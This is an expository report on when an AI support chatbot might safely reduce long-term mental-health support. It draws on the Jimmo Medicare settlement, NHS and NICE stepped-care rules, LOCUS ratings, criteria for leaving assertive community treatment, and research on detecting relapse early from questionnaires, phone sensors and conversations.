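Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, has had to decide whether to pay for care when the patient won't get better. It refused to cover home care for Glenda Jimmo, who was blind and had diabetes, because she was not improving, according to McKnight's. In January 2011 she, other patients and several national organisations sued the government.

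*Jimmo et al v. Health and Human Services Secretary* (U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, 2017) recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that Medicare was applying a "covert rule of thumb" that cut off thousands of people a year. The law did not require patients to improve, but claims processors allegedly refused those who hadn't improved or weren't likely to. The government settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in January 2013.

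The Jimmo settlement confirmed that Medicare coverage of skilled nursing and therapy depends on whether the patient needs skilled care, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding Jimmo Settlement Agreement* by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A patient may need that care to stay the same or to get worse more slowly, and doesn't have to decline before qualifying. Patients can also move from a plan aimed at improvement to one aimed at maintenance, and back again.

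The rule applies only to care that requires a professional's skills, so Medicare won't pay a therapist to lead exercises that a patient's wife could safely lead. It also leaves other restrictions in place, such as the 100-day limit on care in a skilled nursing facility.

The settlement did not end the problem. In 2016 the court found that the government had given providers some incorrect information about the new rule, and in 2017 it ordered a corrective campaign. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helped bring the case, surveyed providers in 2018 and found that 40 percent had never heard of the settlement. The organisation has an interest in showing that the problem persists, and the survey did not count refusals. Still, a company with a good written policy on lasting support could undermine it in a similar way, for instance by judging its staff on how many users "graduate".

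### Improvement and maintenance standards

An improvement standard compares the patient's expected condition with her condition today, while a maintenance standard compares what will happen with care to what will happen without it:

*improvement standard: continue if expected condition with care is better than condition now*

*maintenance standard: continue if expected condition with care is better than expected condition without care*

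Suppose a woman with Parkinson's disease can walk 200 metres. In a year she will manage 180 metres if she has physiotherapy and 100 if she doesn't. Under an improvement standard, she would lose the physiotherapy because she will get worse even with it. Under a maintenance standard, she would keep it because she will be able to walk 80 metres further than she would without it.

Suppose a man with a healing hip can also walk 200 metres, and will reach 400 within a year whether or not he has physiotherapy. His treatment would continue under the improvement standard, although it achieves nothing, and would stop under the maintenance standard. So a maintenance standard can mean less care for some patients, because it depends on what the care is doing. A discontinuation trial tests this, but for a single patient a doctor has to guess.

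Medicare uses the same comparison in its rules for hospital outpatient psychiatry. For many people with long-term illness, CMS counts controlling symptoms and avoiding relapse as improvement, which it measures by comparing the effects of continuing treatment and stopping it. CMS doesn't automatically end coverage when a patient becomes stable. It ends coverage when the evidence clearly shows that she doesn't meet the criteria, for example because she would stay just as well with less treatment. CMS's *Outpatient Psychiatric Care* sets no fixed limit on the length of treatment.

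An AI system that reduced support whenever a user's mood stopped improving would be applying an improvement standard. Four years after the settlement, KFF Health News' *Medicare’s Coverage Of Therapy Services Again Is In Center Of Court Dispute* reported that many older patients could get coverage only once their condition had worsened. When they improved, treatment stopped until they got worse again. An AI system might repeat this pattern with a person who has recurrent depression, withdrawing after every good month and returning after every relapse.

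A maintenance standard would suit the man with bipolar disorder whose nightly conversation keeps his sleep regular, but only if he would sleep worse without it. Medicare's version would not help the widower who wants company, because it doesn't cover purely social programmes, including those for people with chronic mental illness, or day care that mainly offers older people company and recreation. That is a decision about what health insurance should pay for, and an AI service can still count company as a benefit.

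### Needing support and being dependent on it

A person needs support if her life would go worse without it, given what would actually replace it. Whether she is emotionally dependent on that support is a separate question of whether it harms her or her other relationships, and what counts as harm depends partly on what she endorses on reflection. For example, a man who gives up pub quizzes for quiet evenings with a chatbot may have lost something he valued or dropped something he never liked.

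Heavy use, long use and sadness at the thought of stopping do not separate the two. These comparisons are more useful, although nobody has validated them as a test:

| What to look at | Suggests need | Suggests emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | She sleeps, eats or works better when she has the support | She loses sleep or misses work because of it |
| Other people | She sees them as much as before, or more | She cancels plans or hides how much she uses it |
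| Times without it | The problem it relieved comes back | She feels better, but is drawn back anyway |
| Her considered view | Knowing the costs, she would choose it again | She wishes she relied on it less |

The same person can show signs of needing a chatbot's support and of being harmed by relying on it. A woman might depend on a chatbot to get through the night without panicking, and also have stopped answering her sister's calls because the chatbot is easier to talk to. Taking it away might lead her to talk to her sister again, but it would leave her alone with the panic. Evidence of emotional dependence is therefore a reason to change the support, but it does not show that she no longer needs any.

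A user's own view of whether to aim for independence deserves a lot of weight, and at least one AI company's guidance on reliance uses a similar test, based on what users would endorse. But it matters when and how someone asks. A severely depressed user may say she doesn't deserve help, and a user in a manic episode may feel no need for it. It is better to ask when the user is well, and to ask again later. The chatbot should not be the only one to ask, because its wording could influence the answer and its maker may profit from that answer.

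A considered choice also requires an alternative. The widower may say he is happy with his chatbot only because he gave up on other company years ago. If someone finds a volunteer to visit him each week, and he still prefers the chatbot after a few visits, his answer is much stronger evidence of what he wants.

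## What do health services require before they reduce support?

Before health services reduce a patient's care, they consider her symptoms, her history and the help she would have afterwards, as well as her own wishes. Many organise treatment as stepped care. A patient starts with the least intensive treatment likely to work, and staff measure how she is doing to decide whether to move her up or down a level.

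NHS Talking Therapies is England's public service for depression and anxiety. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression manual*, last updated in March 2024, many patients begin with low-intensity help, such as guided self-help, and move to a full course of therapy if that fails. People with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety go straight to the more intensive treatment. Patients fill in questionnaires at every session, so the service has a recent score even for someone who stops coming.

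### Moving up and moving down

The rules for moving patients to more intensive treatment are fairly concrete. NHS England tells services to offer at least one full course of high-intensity therapy to anyone who still has significant symptoms after low-intensity treatment. In *Depression in adults* (2022), NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, advises clinicians to look for the reason if a patient has not responded at all after four weeks on an antidepressant or four to six weeks of therapy. If they can't find and fix a cause, they should discuss other treatments with the patient.

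NHS England advises moving patients down a step "when a less intensive treatment becomes more appropriate", which leaves the therapist to work out when that is. NICE asks services to set clear criteria for entering each level of care, but the same list does not mention criteria for leaving one.

The difference is justified because a patient's scores already show when a treatment has failed. Stepping down requires predicting how she will manage with less help, but her scores so far were all recorded while she had more.

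### What counts as recovery

The service measures depression with the PHQ-9, the 27-point questionnaire that the Woebot and ANTLER trials also used. It asks about the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more makes someone a "case", and a change of 6 or more counts as reliable, meaning that it is probably too large to be measurement error. On the usual anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7, the corresponding figures are 8 and 4. NHS England combines the two scores as follows:

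*recovery = at least one score in the "case" range at the start, and neither at the end*

*reliable improvement = at least one score falls by a reliable amount, and neither rises by a reliable amount*

*reliable recovery = recovery and reliable improvement*

Reliable recovery requires both a large enough improvement and a final score low enough to count as recovered. It excludes a man whose depression score falls from 10 to 9, who may count as recovered although he has barely changed. It also excludes a man whose score falls from 24 to 12, because he has improved a great deal but has not recovered.

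NHS England wants 53 percent of patients who finish a course of treatment to reach reliable recovery by 2028/29. It recognises that services could pursue this target in ways that harm patients. It warns against practices such as discharging people as soon as they cross the recovery threshold, before they have learned enough to stay well and have a plan for preventing relapse. It also says treatment may need to continue despite low symptom scores if a patient still can't work or manage everyday life.

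### A score of 8

Suppose a woman has a course of therapy for depression, without medication. Her PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 8 and her anxiety score from 7 to 6. She has reliably recovered. But she has had three earlier episodes and still sleeps badly. Her colleagues would help her in an emergency, though she confides in nobody.

NICE's guideline lists all three facts as risks for relapse, if her isolation contributed to the depression. For someone at higher risk who got better with therapy alone, NICE recommends discussing whether she wants to continue therapy. If she does, she should have at least four more sessions of the same therapy, refocused on staying well. The therapist should then reassess her risk and whether she needs further follow-up.

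An agent that used the PHQ-9 alone would start to taper, whereas a therapist following NICE's relapse guidance would offer her more treatment. The PHQ-9 has no questions about earlier episodes or friends. Its sleep question could account for up to three of her eight points, but the total doesn't show that. Researchers often require a score below 5 to call someone remitted, so she would not qualify.

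Whether to reduce her support depends on how she would feel without it over the next year. Her score only measures how she has felt during the past fortnight, while she was still receiving it.

However, the four extra sessions NICE describes are far from open-ended support. A group course for preventing relapse usually has eight sessions, with optional extra ones over the following year. Even befriending, which NICE suggests for some people with chronic depression, typically lasts two to six months. The guideline is more open-ended about antidepressants, which patients can keep taking with a review at least every six months. It supports continuing to help this woman after she has "recovered", but it does not establish that she needs lifelong support from a chatbot.

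### Seven ratings instead of one

American services often use a broader tool called LOCUS to choose a level of care. The American Association of Community Psychiatrists' *Level of Care Utilization System for Psychiatric and Addiction Services* (2016) rates six dimensions from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). One dimension, the person's surroundings, has separate ratings for stress and support, so the total runs from 7 to 35.

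Level One, the lowest level of treatment, is for people stepping down after a substantial recovery. They usually have at least an hour of therapy every three months, see a doctor every three to six months, and can get emergency help at any hour. AACP says this level should stay available for as long as a person needs it, like visits to a family doctor.

Here is how a clinician might rate the woman with a score of 8. The ratings are illustrative, since real assessments use AACP's software.

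| Dimension | Her rating | Highest rating for Level One |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm | 2 | 2 |
| Daily functioning | 2 | 2 |
| Other illness or substance use | 1 | 2 |
| Surroundings: stress | 2 | 4 for stress and support combined |
| Surroundings: support | 3 | 4 for stress and support combined |
| Response to past treatment | 2 | 2 |
| Engagement with recovery | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 13 |

She misses Level One by one point, so she belongs at Level Two, where people usually have at least an hour of treatment every four weeks. If she had someone to confide in, her support rating might improve to 2, and she would qualify to step down with the same symptoms. The ratings make the reasoning visible, but they still depend on judgement. If the clinician judged her insomnia to be a significant disturbance, her rating for functioning would rise to 3 and she would stay at Level Two even with a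 good friend.

In a guide for patients and families, the insurer Aetna explains that a less intensive service may suit someone with serious difficulties in daily life if their surroundings are supportive or they have responded very well to treatment before.

AACP has two rules that would suit an AI agent. A rater who is unsure between two ratings should generally choose the higher one, provided that it is more likely than not to apply. If the right lower level of care isn't available, the patient should normally stay at her current level. For example, if someone has nightly conversations and weekly contact would be ideal but nobody offers it, a service following the second rule would normally continue the nightly conversations.

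AACP tells raters to judge people in locked or protected housing by the conditions they would meet outside. Yet a person with an effective assertive community treatment team, the intensive kind of team that grew out of the Madison experiment, automatically gets the best rating for support. Taken literally, this rule means a man with no friends or family would be rated as well supported because of the team he might lose. Copying it would be dangerous, so a chatbot should leave itself out when it rates a user's support.

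The evidence for LOCUS is also weaker than its precise scores might lead readers to expect. AACP describes it as a product of expert consensus, validated by its users' long satisfaction with it. That satisfaction shows that clinicians find it useful, but it doesn't show that people who step down at 13 points do better than if they had stayed. The rating for risk of harm needs particular caution. NHS England tells clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk, because staff had rated four out of five patients who died by suicide as low risk at their last contact. It recommends a safety plan for everyone.

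Los Angeles County (2026) still uses LOCUS and tells staff to repeat the assessment every six months, or whenever a client's condition or circumstances change. If a user's only friend emigrated, her LOCUS support rating should change that week, though her PHQ-9 score might not.

### Leaving an assertive community treatment team

The criteria for leaving an assertive team are among the most explicit rules for reducing support. What counts as evidence that a person is ready to leave varies from place to place.

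Oregon Administrative Rules' *ACT Transition to Less Intensive Services and Discharge* allows a person to move to less intensive services once they have met their individual goals and shown that they can function at work, socially and in caring for themselves without the team's continuing help. They can also leave by asking to. If they move away, the team must arrange a new provider and stay in touch with them until the new service starts.

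In Arizona, Mercy Care's *ACT EXIT Criteria Screening Tool* relies more on the person's record. The criteria include more than a year without a psychiatric hospital stay, a year without an overnight stay in a crisis unit, and, with some exceptions, two years without involvement in the criminal justice system. They also include whether the person has already stayed stable with minimal contact with the team. This item is the most useful for a designer because it tests a reduction before making it permanent.

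Community Behavioral Health (2021), which manages publicly funded mental health care in Philadelphia, lets people keep their team if withdrawing it would probably hold back their improvement or quickly bring back symptoms that lighter support couldn't manage. It also requires evidence that the help available in the community doesn't meet their needs. The rule resembles the maintenance standard from the *Jimmo* settlement.

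The three rules could give different answers for the same man. Suppose he has stayed out of hospital for 18 months, but only because someone visits every day to see that he takes his medication. He has most of the record that Arizona's checklist requires but would fail its test of minimal contact. He would also fail Oregon's test of functioning without the team, and he would have a strong case for staying under Philadelphia's rule. A patient's record of good months is informative only if the clinician also considers how much help he needed to achieve it.

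### How people fare afterwards

Few people move from assertive community treatment to less intensive services. In *Clinical Factors Associated with Successful Discharge from Assertive Community Treatment*, Bromley, Mikesell and colleagues (2017) followed 240 American veterans receiving this treatment, and staff discharged 21 of them (9 percent) to less intensive services during the study.

*Transitioning clients from assertive community treatment to traditional mental health services* compares 48 people who moved successfully to an ordinary community clinic with 19 who had to return to the assertive team or dropped out of the clinic's care. The two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, demographics or treatment. The study was small enough to have missed a real difference, but its findings don't help predict for whom the move will fail. A way back to the assertive team therefore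 looks essential, since the move failed for 28 percent of the 67 people even though their clinicians had presumably thought them ready.

Results from New York State are more encouraging. *Time in Assertive Community Treatment* describes a statewide effort to move people on sooner, begun as teams neared full capacity. People spent less time with the teams, and a larger share met their treatment objectives. Among those who left, more received outpatient follow-up and fewer went into psychiatric hospital than before the initiative. But this was a comparison over time, so other changes in the state's services may have contributed. Teams under pressure to free places might also have recorded objectives as met more readily. The rise in follow-up also shows that these people moved to other care.

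Relapse is common after low-intensity therapy too. Ali and colleagues (2017) measured depression and anxiety every month for a year in 439 people in England who had finished low-intensity CBT in remission. Just over half relapsed, most of them within six months. People who ended treatment with mild depressive symptoms, a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9, were at higher risk. The woman who scored 8 would be in that group. The study didn't compare stopping therapy with continuing it, so it doesn't show how many relapses more sessions would have prevented.

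New York's reason for moving people on applies much less to chatbots. A therapist who keeps seeing one patient can't see another, so a service with a waiting list may be right to end treatment that is still helping a little. A chatbot's conversations cost money, but one user's nightly chat doesn't normally prevent another user from having one, so the case for reducing support depends on whether it would be better for the user. For example, she may find daily check-ins a burden, or they may be replacing time with other people.

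### Professional duties when care ends

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as amended in 2017, requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is not likely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. They may also end it if the client, or someone close to the client, threatens or endangers them. Unless the client or an insurer prevents it, psychologists must first talk the ending through with the client, which the code calls pretermination counselling, and suggest other providers where appropriate.

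None of these grounds is a time limit, and none requires ending therapy that a client still needs and is benefiting from. Under the code, a psychologist should also stop seeing a client whom the sessions aren't helping, however attached the client has become. If a user is still as depressed as ever after a year of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot should be helping her find something else.

American law requires less. A doctor or therapist may be liable for patient abandonment if they end treatment on their own initiative while the patient still needs it, without reasonable notice or a fair chance to find a replacement, and the patient is harmed as a result. The details vary by state. A clinician who gives proper notice can usually end care lawfully even if the patient still needs it, and the law does not guarantee that the patient will find someone else. Premature abandonment, meaning ending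 needed support when nothing adequate replaces it, is therefore broader than legal abandonment.

These duties apply to clinicians, not general-purpose chatbots. The duties also assume that the person ending care knows the patient well enough to judge her need for it.

In its guidelines on continuity of care, AACP says it would prefer services to stop using the word "discharge", because it suggests that one provider's responsibility has ended completely, which allows patients to fall between services. It recommends a "transition" in which the old and new providers are both responsible for a while, and patients try the new arrangement before the old one ends. Patients should know whom to contact if something goes wrong and how the service will try to re-engage them if they drop out. The Florida Department of Children and Families similarly expects its assertive teams to make transitions gradual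 and to involve the next provider. AACP admits that fully joined-up services are still an ideal in most places. Critical Time Intervention comes close to what AACP describes, with months of overlap between the caseworker and local services.

### Conditions for reducing an AI system's support

The rules for human services suggest five conditions that an agent should check before it proposes gradually reducing support for someone who may need it long term. No service has tested these conditions as a set with chatbots.

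| Condition | What should be true | Can a chatbot verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained remission | The user has had few or no symptoms for many months, and her daily life is going well | No. It has only her own reports |
| Low relapse risk | She has had few earlier episodes, has no residual symptoms, and is free of lasting problems, such as isolation, that contributed to her illness | No. She can describe her history, but she may forget episodes or not know her diagnosis |
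| Other support in place | A person or service is already helping her, and the help would be enough without the chatbot | No, unless that person or service confirms it |
| The user's agreement | She understands what will change, has agreed while well, and can refuse without losing anything | Partly. It can record that she agreed, but not whether she felt hopeless or wanted to please it |
| A route back | She can restore the earlier level of support immediately, without having to prove that she is ill | Partly. It can check its own settings, but not whether a clinic would accept her or the company will keep the service running |

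The number of months that counts as sustained is a matter of judgement. Mercy Care asks for at least a year without a hospital stay. But many people relapse badly without going into hospital, so a year of few symptoms would be a stricter and more relevant test for someone with recurrent depression.

An agent should require all five conditions, because strength in one doesn't make up for the absence of another. A user who has a devoted sister but no way to resume check-ins is still at risk if the sister falls ill. If the agent can't tell whether a condition holds, AACP's preference for caution suggests treating it as unmet, at least for people whose relapses are severe.

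That would rule out most tapers that an agent could start on its own authority, since it can't fully verify any of the five conditions. With the user's permission, a clinician could confirm her history, and her sister could confirm that she has agreed to ring on Sundays. Without such confirmation, the agent could still offer a short trial of fewer check-ins with a fixed review date, as long as the user can end it at any time. If she asks for less contact, she doesn't have to meet any conditions, just as people in Oregon can leave an assertive team by asking.

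These requirements would be excessive for a student who used a chatbot during his exams and has never been seriously ill. If the agent contacts him less and he misses it, he can start a conversation himself and has probably lost little. The same mistake could leave the woman with three earlier episodes ill for several months.

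## Can relapse be detected early enough to restore support?

Being able to restore support helps only if someone notices in time that the user needs it. Users may not ask, because people who are becoming ill often don't recognise it, and some are afraid of what will happen if they say so. An agent that reduces its support might watch for early signs of relapse and restore support before the user relapses fully. Researchers have worked on early detection for more than thirty years, mostly in people with schizophrenia. Their methods miss many relapses, and in ordinary use most of their alarms would probably be false.

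### Early-warning signs

An early-warning sign is a change in mood, sleep, thought or behaviour that tends to come before a relapse. Typical signs include anxiety, low mood, poor sleep and suspiciousness. In 1989 Max Birchwood and colleagues pioneered a systematic way to monitor people with schizophrenia for such signs. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* (Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues, 2013) reports that about three-quarters of patients' relatives had noticed changes two to four weeks before a relapse.

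Early signs of relapse vary a lot from person to person. For *Comparing early signs and basic symptoms as methods for predicting psychotic relapse* (2018), Eisner, Drake and colleagues interviewed 23 people about the weeks before their latest relapse. The interviewees described 79 different experiences, most of which were reported by only one or two people. One person couldn't decide which sandwich to buy, and another found that birdsong seemed to go straight into their head.

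This variety is the reason for drawing up a personal "relapse signature", a list of the changes that came before someone's earlier relapses. But the list depends on hindsight, and 14 of the 23 also had some of the subtler experiences at times unrelated to a relapse.

Researchers judge a warning method by its sensitivity, the share of relapses it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-relapses it leaves unflagged. A review by Eisner's team found that sensitivity ranged from 10 to 80 percent across studies of early signs (median 61), and specificity from 38 to 100 percent (median 81). *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis* (Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2020) cites these figures and adds that detection improved when staff checked at least fortnightly and asked about both mood and psychotic symptoms.

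Acting on early signs may still prevent relapses. Gumley and colleagues describe a Cochrane review of 15 trials, with 1,502 participants, in which people who learned to recognise and manage their early signs relapsed about half as often as others. But the trials were of poor quality, and the reviewers did not recommend the approach for routine use. Monitoring also brings extra contact with staff, which may account for some of the benefit.

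### How much warning is there?

Some relapses begin within days of the first noticeable symptoms. Emsley and colleagues describe a survey of 145 patients with schizophrenia and 80 relatives. About half of the patients and two-thirds of the relatives said that at least a week passed between these symptoms and the relapse, but 7 to 8 percent of the patients and 11 percent of the relatives said that less than a day passed. In Emsley and colleagues' own studies, patients were still in remission at the last visit before they relapsed, although more frequent visits might have picked up subtler changes.

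Two studies that tracked symptoms as they happened give very different estimates of how early symptoms worsen before a relapse. *Trajectories and changes in individual items of positive and negative syndrome scale* (Wang, Gopal and colleagues, 2018) analysed 267 relapses in trials run by the drug company Janssen and found that delusions, suspiciousness and similar symptoms started to increase only seven to ten days beforehand. *mHealth-Assisted Detection of Precursors to Relapse in Schizophrenia* (Buck, Hallgren and colleagues, 2021) found a slow increase in hallucinations and fears of being harmed over the 100 days before relapse.

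The studies may disagree partly because researchers dated relapses differently. Most relapses in the Janssen trials counted as soon as a patient's symptom ratings had risen far enough. In Buck and colleagues' study, 22 of 27 relapses involved admission to a psychiatric hospital, which can come well after symptoms get worse. Measuring up to the admission date would make the warning period look longer.

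Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting a relapse early requires checks at least once a week. If the warning period lasts ten days and a chatbot has tapered to one check-in a month, the chance of a check-in falling within that period is only about one in three. As with antidepressants, restarting treatment after a relapse doesn't always work. Emsley and colleagues report that antipsychotic medication stops working for about one in six patients after a relapse.

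### Short questionnaires and phone sensors

Phones make frequent checks practical. Buck and colleagues used a system called CrossCheck to send ten questions to 61 people with schizophrenia or a similar illness every Monday, Wednesday and Friday for a year. Participants rated, for example, how much voices had bothered them or how well they had slept, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (extremely). The questions took less than two minutes to answer, and the researchers compared each person's answers with that person's own average.

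Twenty people relapsed, some more than once. On the day of a relapse, their fear of being harmed was about 0.2 points above their usual level on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that something changes before relapse, but the difference is too small to show which person is about to relapse.

*Passive sensing* asks the user nothing. The phone or a smartwatch records movement, location, calls, signs of sleep and sometimes the amount of speech nearby. A method called anomaly detection then looks for unusual days:

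1. The software collects data while the person is well.
2. It learns what that person's ordinary days look like.
3. It scores each new day by how far it departs from that pattern.
4. It flags days that score above a set limit.

The software can learn mostly from healthy days, which helps because relapses are rare. But it can't determine why a day is unusual. A man who stays at home for four days and rings nobody may be withdrawing from people or may have flu.

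*Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 60 people in which anomalies were about twice as common in the 30 days before a relapse as in stable periods. But *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* summarises a study of 76 patients in which software flagged 188 anomalies and only 13 (7 percent) were linked to a relapse.

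*Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) found just ten studies that had used AI to detect relapse, several of which analysed the same patients. The studies had between 7 and 268 participants. Most of the reported sensitivities were between 25 and 77 percent, and only 6 percent of the alarms from the model with 77 percent sensitivity were correct.

Few of the studies tested their software on a separate group of patients. One that did first trained its software on smartwatch heart data from seven people, where it detected 99 percent of relapses and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. In 30 new patients, it detected 85 percent of relapses and 76 percent of its alarms were correct. The results in new patients are still impressive, but 30 people are too few to rely on, and the share of correct alarms would fall if relapses were rarer in everyday use than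 in the test data.

Recent reviews differ in how hopeful they are. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026) cites a study in which phone data helped predict relapse in schizophrenia with 73 percent accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If 3 percent of people relapse in a given month, software that never raises an alarm will be 97 percent accurate. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* (2026) warns against treating phone sensing as a validated early-warning system.

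The results for bipolar disorder are no better. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) used location data from 28 people who had 46 episodes of depression or high mood between them. No measure of their movements exceeded 70 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. An earlier analysis of the same group is mildly encouraging for an agent that can ask users about their mood, because people's own mood ratings identified current episodes better than passive sensing did. Predicting episodes in advance remained difficult.

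### Depression and moods that recover slowly

One theory holds that people recover more slowly from small upsets as a relapse into depression approaches. It comes from research on lakes, the climate and financial markets, where some systems show the same "critical slowing down" before a sudden shift. Someone who is well might feel hopeless after an argument but recover by the evening. If she were close to a relapse, the same argument might leave her feeling low for days. Her mood ratings would then vary more and become more autocorrelated, meaning that each would more closely resemble the one before it.

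Much of the early excitement came from a study of one man with a history of depression, who rated his moods up to ten times a day while he came off an antidepressant. The autocorrelation in his ratings rose before he relapsed. But *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system via change point detection* points out that the original analysis didn't test whether the rise was statistically significant.

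Later results are less encouraging. In *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, at least one warning signal came before every new episode. But raised autocorrelation was nearly as common when no episode followed (an average of 4.3 moods) as before a depressive episode (4.5). The signals often differed between two episodes in the same person, which is also a problem for the idea of a stable relapse signature. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* found that autocorrelation was linked to people's current depression but not to an increase in it a year later.

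*Control charts* are a simpler method, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. They look for a lasting change in a person's average rating and not in how quickly the rating recovers. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, set out the calculation, which begins with a baseline period while the person is well:

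*standardised rating = (today's rating − baseline average) ÷ baseline standard deviation*

*running score = 0.9 × yesterday's running score + 0.1 × today's standardised rating*

With these settings, the chart raises an alarm when the running score exceeds about 0.55. If the person stays well, it should give a false alarm once every 370 readings on average.

Suppose a woman's daily restlessness rating averages 30 out of 100 during the baseline period, with a standard deviation of 10. One day at 60 raises her running score from 0 to 0.30, which is too low for an alarm. A second consecutive day at 60 raises it to 0.57 and sets off the alarm. If her restlessness instead rises to 40 and stays there, the alarm goes off on the eighth day. An isolated bad day therefore doesn't trigger the alarm, but a smaller change that lasts does.

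*The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* applied this method to the man who was coming off his antidepressant. His taper began on day 42, and his restlessness crossed the limit on day 51. He relapsed around day 127, so his doctors might have had time to pause the taper. His ratings of feeling "down" crossed the limit only briefly before the relapse and did not stay above it until 12 days afterwards, so a system that tracked only sadness would have reacted too late.

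*Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) tested whether increases in restlessness could warn of recurrence in 41 people who had recovered from depression and were stopping their antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months. Charts of these ratings flagged 15 of the 22 people whose depressive symptoms returned, 10 of them at least a month in advance. They also flagged 5 of the 19 people who stayed well.

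Three-quarters of the alarms were therefore right, but more than half of this group relapsed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 22 percent would be right in a group where only 10 percent relapsed. Stopping an antidepressant can itself make people restless, so the charts might also work less well for someone who loses only a chatbot's support.

A run of bad luck can look like illness on a chart. Schreuder and colleagues adjusted for unpleasant events and weekends, and in simulated data the adjusted charts gave warnings up to 16 readings earlier without raising more false alarms. The advantage was greatest when events strongly affected mood. A chatbot might be well placed to use this method, since users may mention unpleasant events such as a car breaking down or a quarrel with a brother.

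### Reading relapse from conversations

A chatbot already has a record of what its users write, and relapse can change how people use language. Ghelfi and colleagues reviewed ten studies, none of which used conversations with a chatbot. The closest studies analysed social media posts and internet searches. The reviewers recommend that future research try large language models.

In one study of 51 people's Facebook archives, posts contained more swearing and more words about anger and death around the time of a relapse. Software trained on the posts raised an alarm in 38 percent of cases when a relapse was near and 29 percent of cases when none was. In a larger study of posts on several platforms, accuracy was 81 percent. In a third study, people typed shorter internet searches around a relapse.

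Conversations with a chatbot might reveal more than posts because they are private and the chatbot can ask follow-up questions. They are also harder to interpret because the chatbot's replies influence what the user writes next, and an update that makes the chatbot chattier could look like a change in the user.

An agent that knows a user's relapse signature should ask directly about the items on it, because a relaxed conversation may not bring out early signs. Eisner and colleagues first asked people open questions about the time before their relapse, and 35 percent described at least one of the subtle changes in perception or thinking the researchers were looking for. When the researchers went through a checklist, 70 percent did.

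### EMPOWER and the experience of being monitored

The EMPOWER trial tested a system that combined monitoring with human help. Researchers randomly assigned community mental health services in Glasgow and Melbourne either to offer the system or to continue as usual. The participants had schizophrenia or a similar illness and had relapsed within the previous two years. *Digital smartphone intervention*, the full report, lists 73 participants, 42 of them in the EMPOWER group.

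People in that group answered questions about their well-being on a phone app every day. Their answers from the first 28 days set a personal baseline. If later answers departed from it in a way that suggested early signs of relapse, an algorithm prompted a clinician to check on the person. The app also sent advice on managing symptoms. According to *Using EMPOWER in daily life*, peer support workers helped people set up the app and phoned them every fortnight, and the project lent phones to those who didn't have one.

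Monitoring proved feasible, though the standard for app use was low. Physician's Weekly reports that 71 percent of the group completed more than a third of the daily monitoring. The trial tested whether a larger one would be practical, and its 73 participants were too few to show reliably whether the system prevents relapse.

*The EMPOWER blended digital intervention for relapse prevention* (2022) reports that the trial's app group was less afraid of relapse after a year, although the margin of error just includes no difference. The researchers also recorded 13 harmful events related to the app, one of them serious. These affected 11 people, about a quarter of the group. Monitoring may reassure some people, while a daily question about voices may make others worry about hearing them.

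*Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* (Allan, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2019) reports on focus groups held before the trial with 149 patients, carers and staff. Patients worried about data privacy and feared that the app would replace access to services. Carers expected some patients to enter inaccurate answers.

Scanning conversations would be more intrusive than a questionnaire, because people may tell a chatbot about an affair, a debt or a relative's illness. A user might also stop mentioning that she sleeps badly if she knew it could prompt a call from her clinic. She should be able to agree to a weekly questionnaire while refusing analysis of her messages, and to stop either without losing the conversations.

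### Most alarms would be false

The median figures from the early-signs review show how a typical method might perform in practice. Suppose a service monitors 1,000 people with psychosis for a month and 3 percent relapse. That monthly rate is close to the one Gumley and colleagues give, 28 percent within a year.

If 30 people in a group of 1,000 relapse, a method with 61 percent sensitivity will flag about 18 of them and miss 12. If the method has 81 percent specificity, it will also wrongly flag 19 percent of the 970 people who don't relapse, or about 184. About 9 percent of the 202 alarms will be correct.

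| Relapse rate per month | Relapses flagged | Relapses missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 188 | 3% |
| 3% | 18 | 12 | 184 | 9% |
| 10% | 61 | 39 | 171 | 26% |

The studies behind the medians monitored people in different ways and over different periods, so this is only a rough guide. But the problem does not depend on the exact figures, because when relapse is rare, even a modest error rate among the many people who stay well produces more false alarms than true ones.

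How much that matters depends on what the chatbot does after an alarm. If it sends a friendly message asking how the user is sleeping, someone who stays well will get about two unnecessary messages a year. Few people would mind, and the 18 people who are relapsing might get help sooner.

If each alarm triggers an emergency call, crisis staff or police will contact ten people who are not relapsing for every one who is. An unwanted visit can be frightening, and it could make detection worse because the person may answer "fine" from then on. Gumley and colleagues say that some people already avoid telling staff about early signs because they fear hospital admission.

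The response to an alert can be too strong for the evidence, as it was in a Czech system called ITAREPS. The system monitored people by weekly text message, and after an alert, their psychiatrist was supposed to increase their medication by 20 percent within 24 hours. In a trial, psychiatrists followed the protocol only 39 percent of the time, largely because it conflicted with their own judgement. In later work, involving nurses in assessing the alerts improved adherence. An alert is therefore better used as a reason to find out more, and as one of several factors in an agent's decision about how much support to give.

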